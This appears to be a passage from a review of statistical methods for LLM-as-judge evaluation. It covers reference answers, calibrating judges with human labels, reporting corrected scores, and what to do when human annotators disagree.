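In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They note that savings can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. Reference matching is one example. On the solar-cell questions, the error rates that Han and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 imply a factor of more than 20 with the reference and about 1.5 without it. A reference answer can therefore save far more labelling than a statistical correction, but only for questions that have one.

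*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares using human labels to check answers directly, without a judge, with using them to calibrate a judge. The better choice depends on how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and on what each kind of review costs.

### Reporting a score from a model judge

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was often highest when agreement was almost perfect. This may be because a judge with little random error gives very narrow intervals, so even a small bias can look significant.

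Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, a ρ² of 0.4 makes each human label worth at most 1.7 labels used without the judge. Arawjo's software doesn't produce corrected statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. That is a low minimum, since 15 labels would leave an interval of about ±13 points in the lenient-judge example.

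Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is corrected, by which method and with how many labels, and whether those labels came from each model or only one. Reports should also give s, c and s + c − 1, with intervals, and show how much these differ between the models compared. If the judge is poor or treats the models very differently, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator that gives the best result. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues also ask for evidence that the judge gives consistent verdicts.

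### When the human labels disagree

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. That is reasonable when people disagree because someone has made a mistake. For example, the students who labelled phone-agent runs for Wang, Gu and colleagues settled their disagreements by discussion. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, disagreements over 80 of 360 labels also had to be resolved, but the main conclusions held when the researchers used only the labels on which both annotators had initially agreed.

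For descriptive answers, the formula may have no single p to recover, because careful experts can disagree even after discussion. Suppose two shop owners read an agent's summaries of customer complaints. One accepts 50% of them, and the other accepts 60% because she doesn't mind when a summary leaves out slow delivery. Labels from the first owner would correct the judge's score towards 50%, and labels from the second towards 60%. More labels would narrow the interval around either figure without showing which owner is right.

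Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When neither is true, they suggest, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of one correct verdict. A benchmark's designers could, for example, estimate the share of shop owners who would accept each summary. They would still have to decide which owners to ask, and whether a summary that 60% of them accept is good enough.
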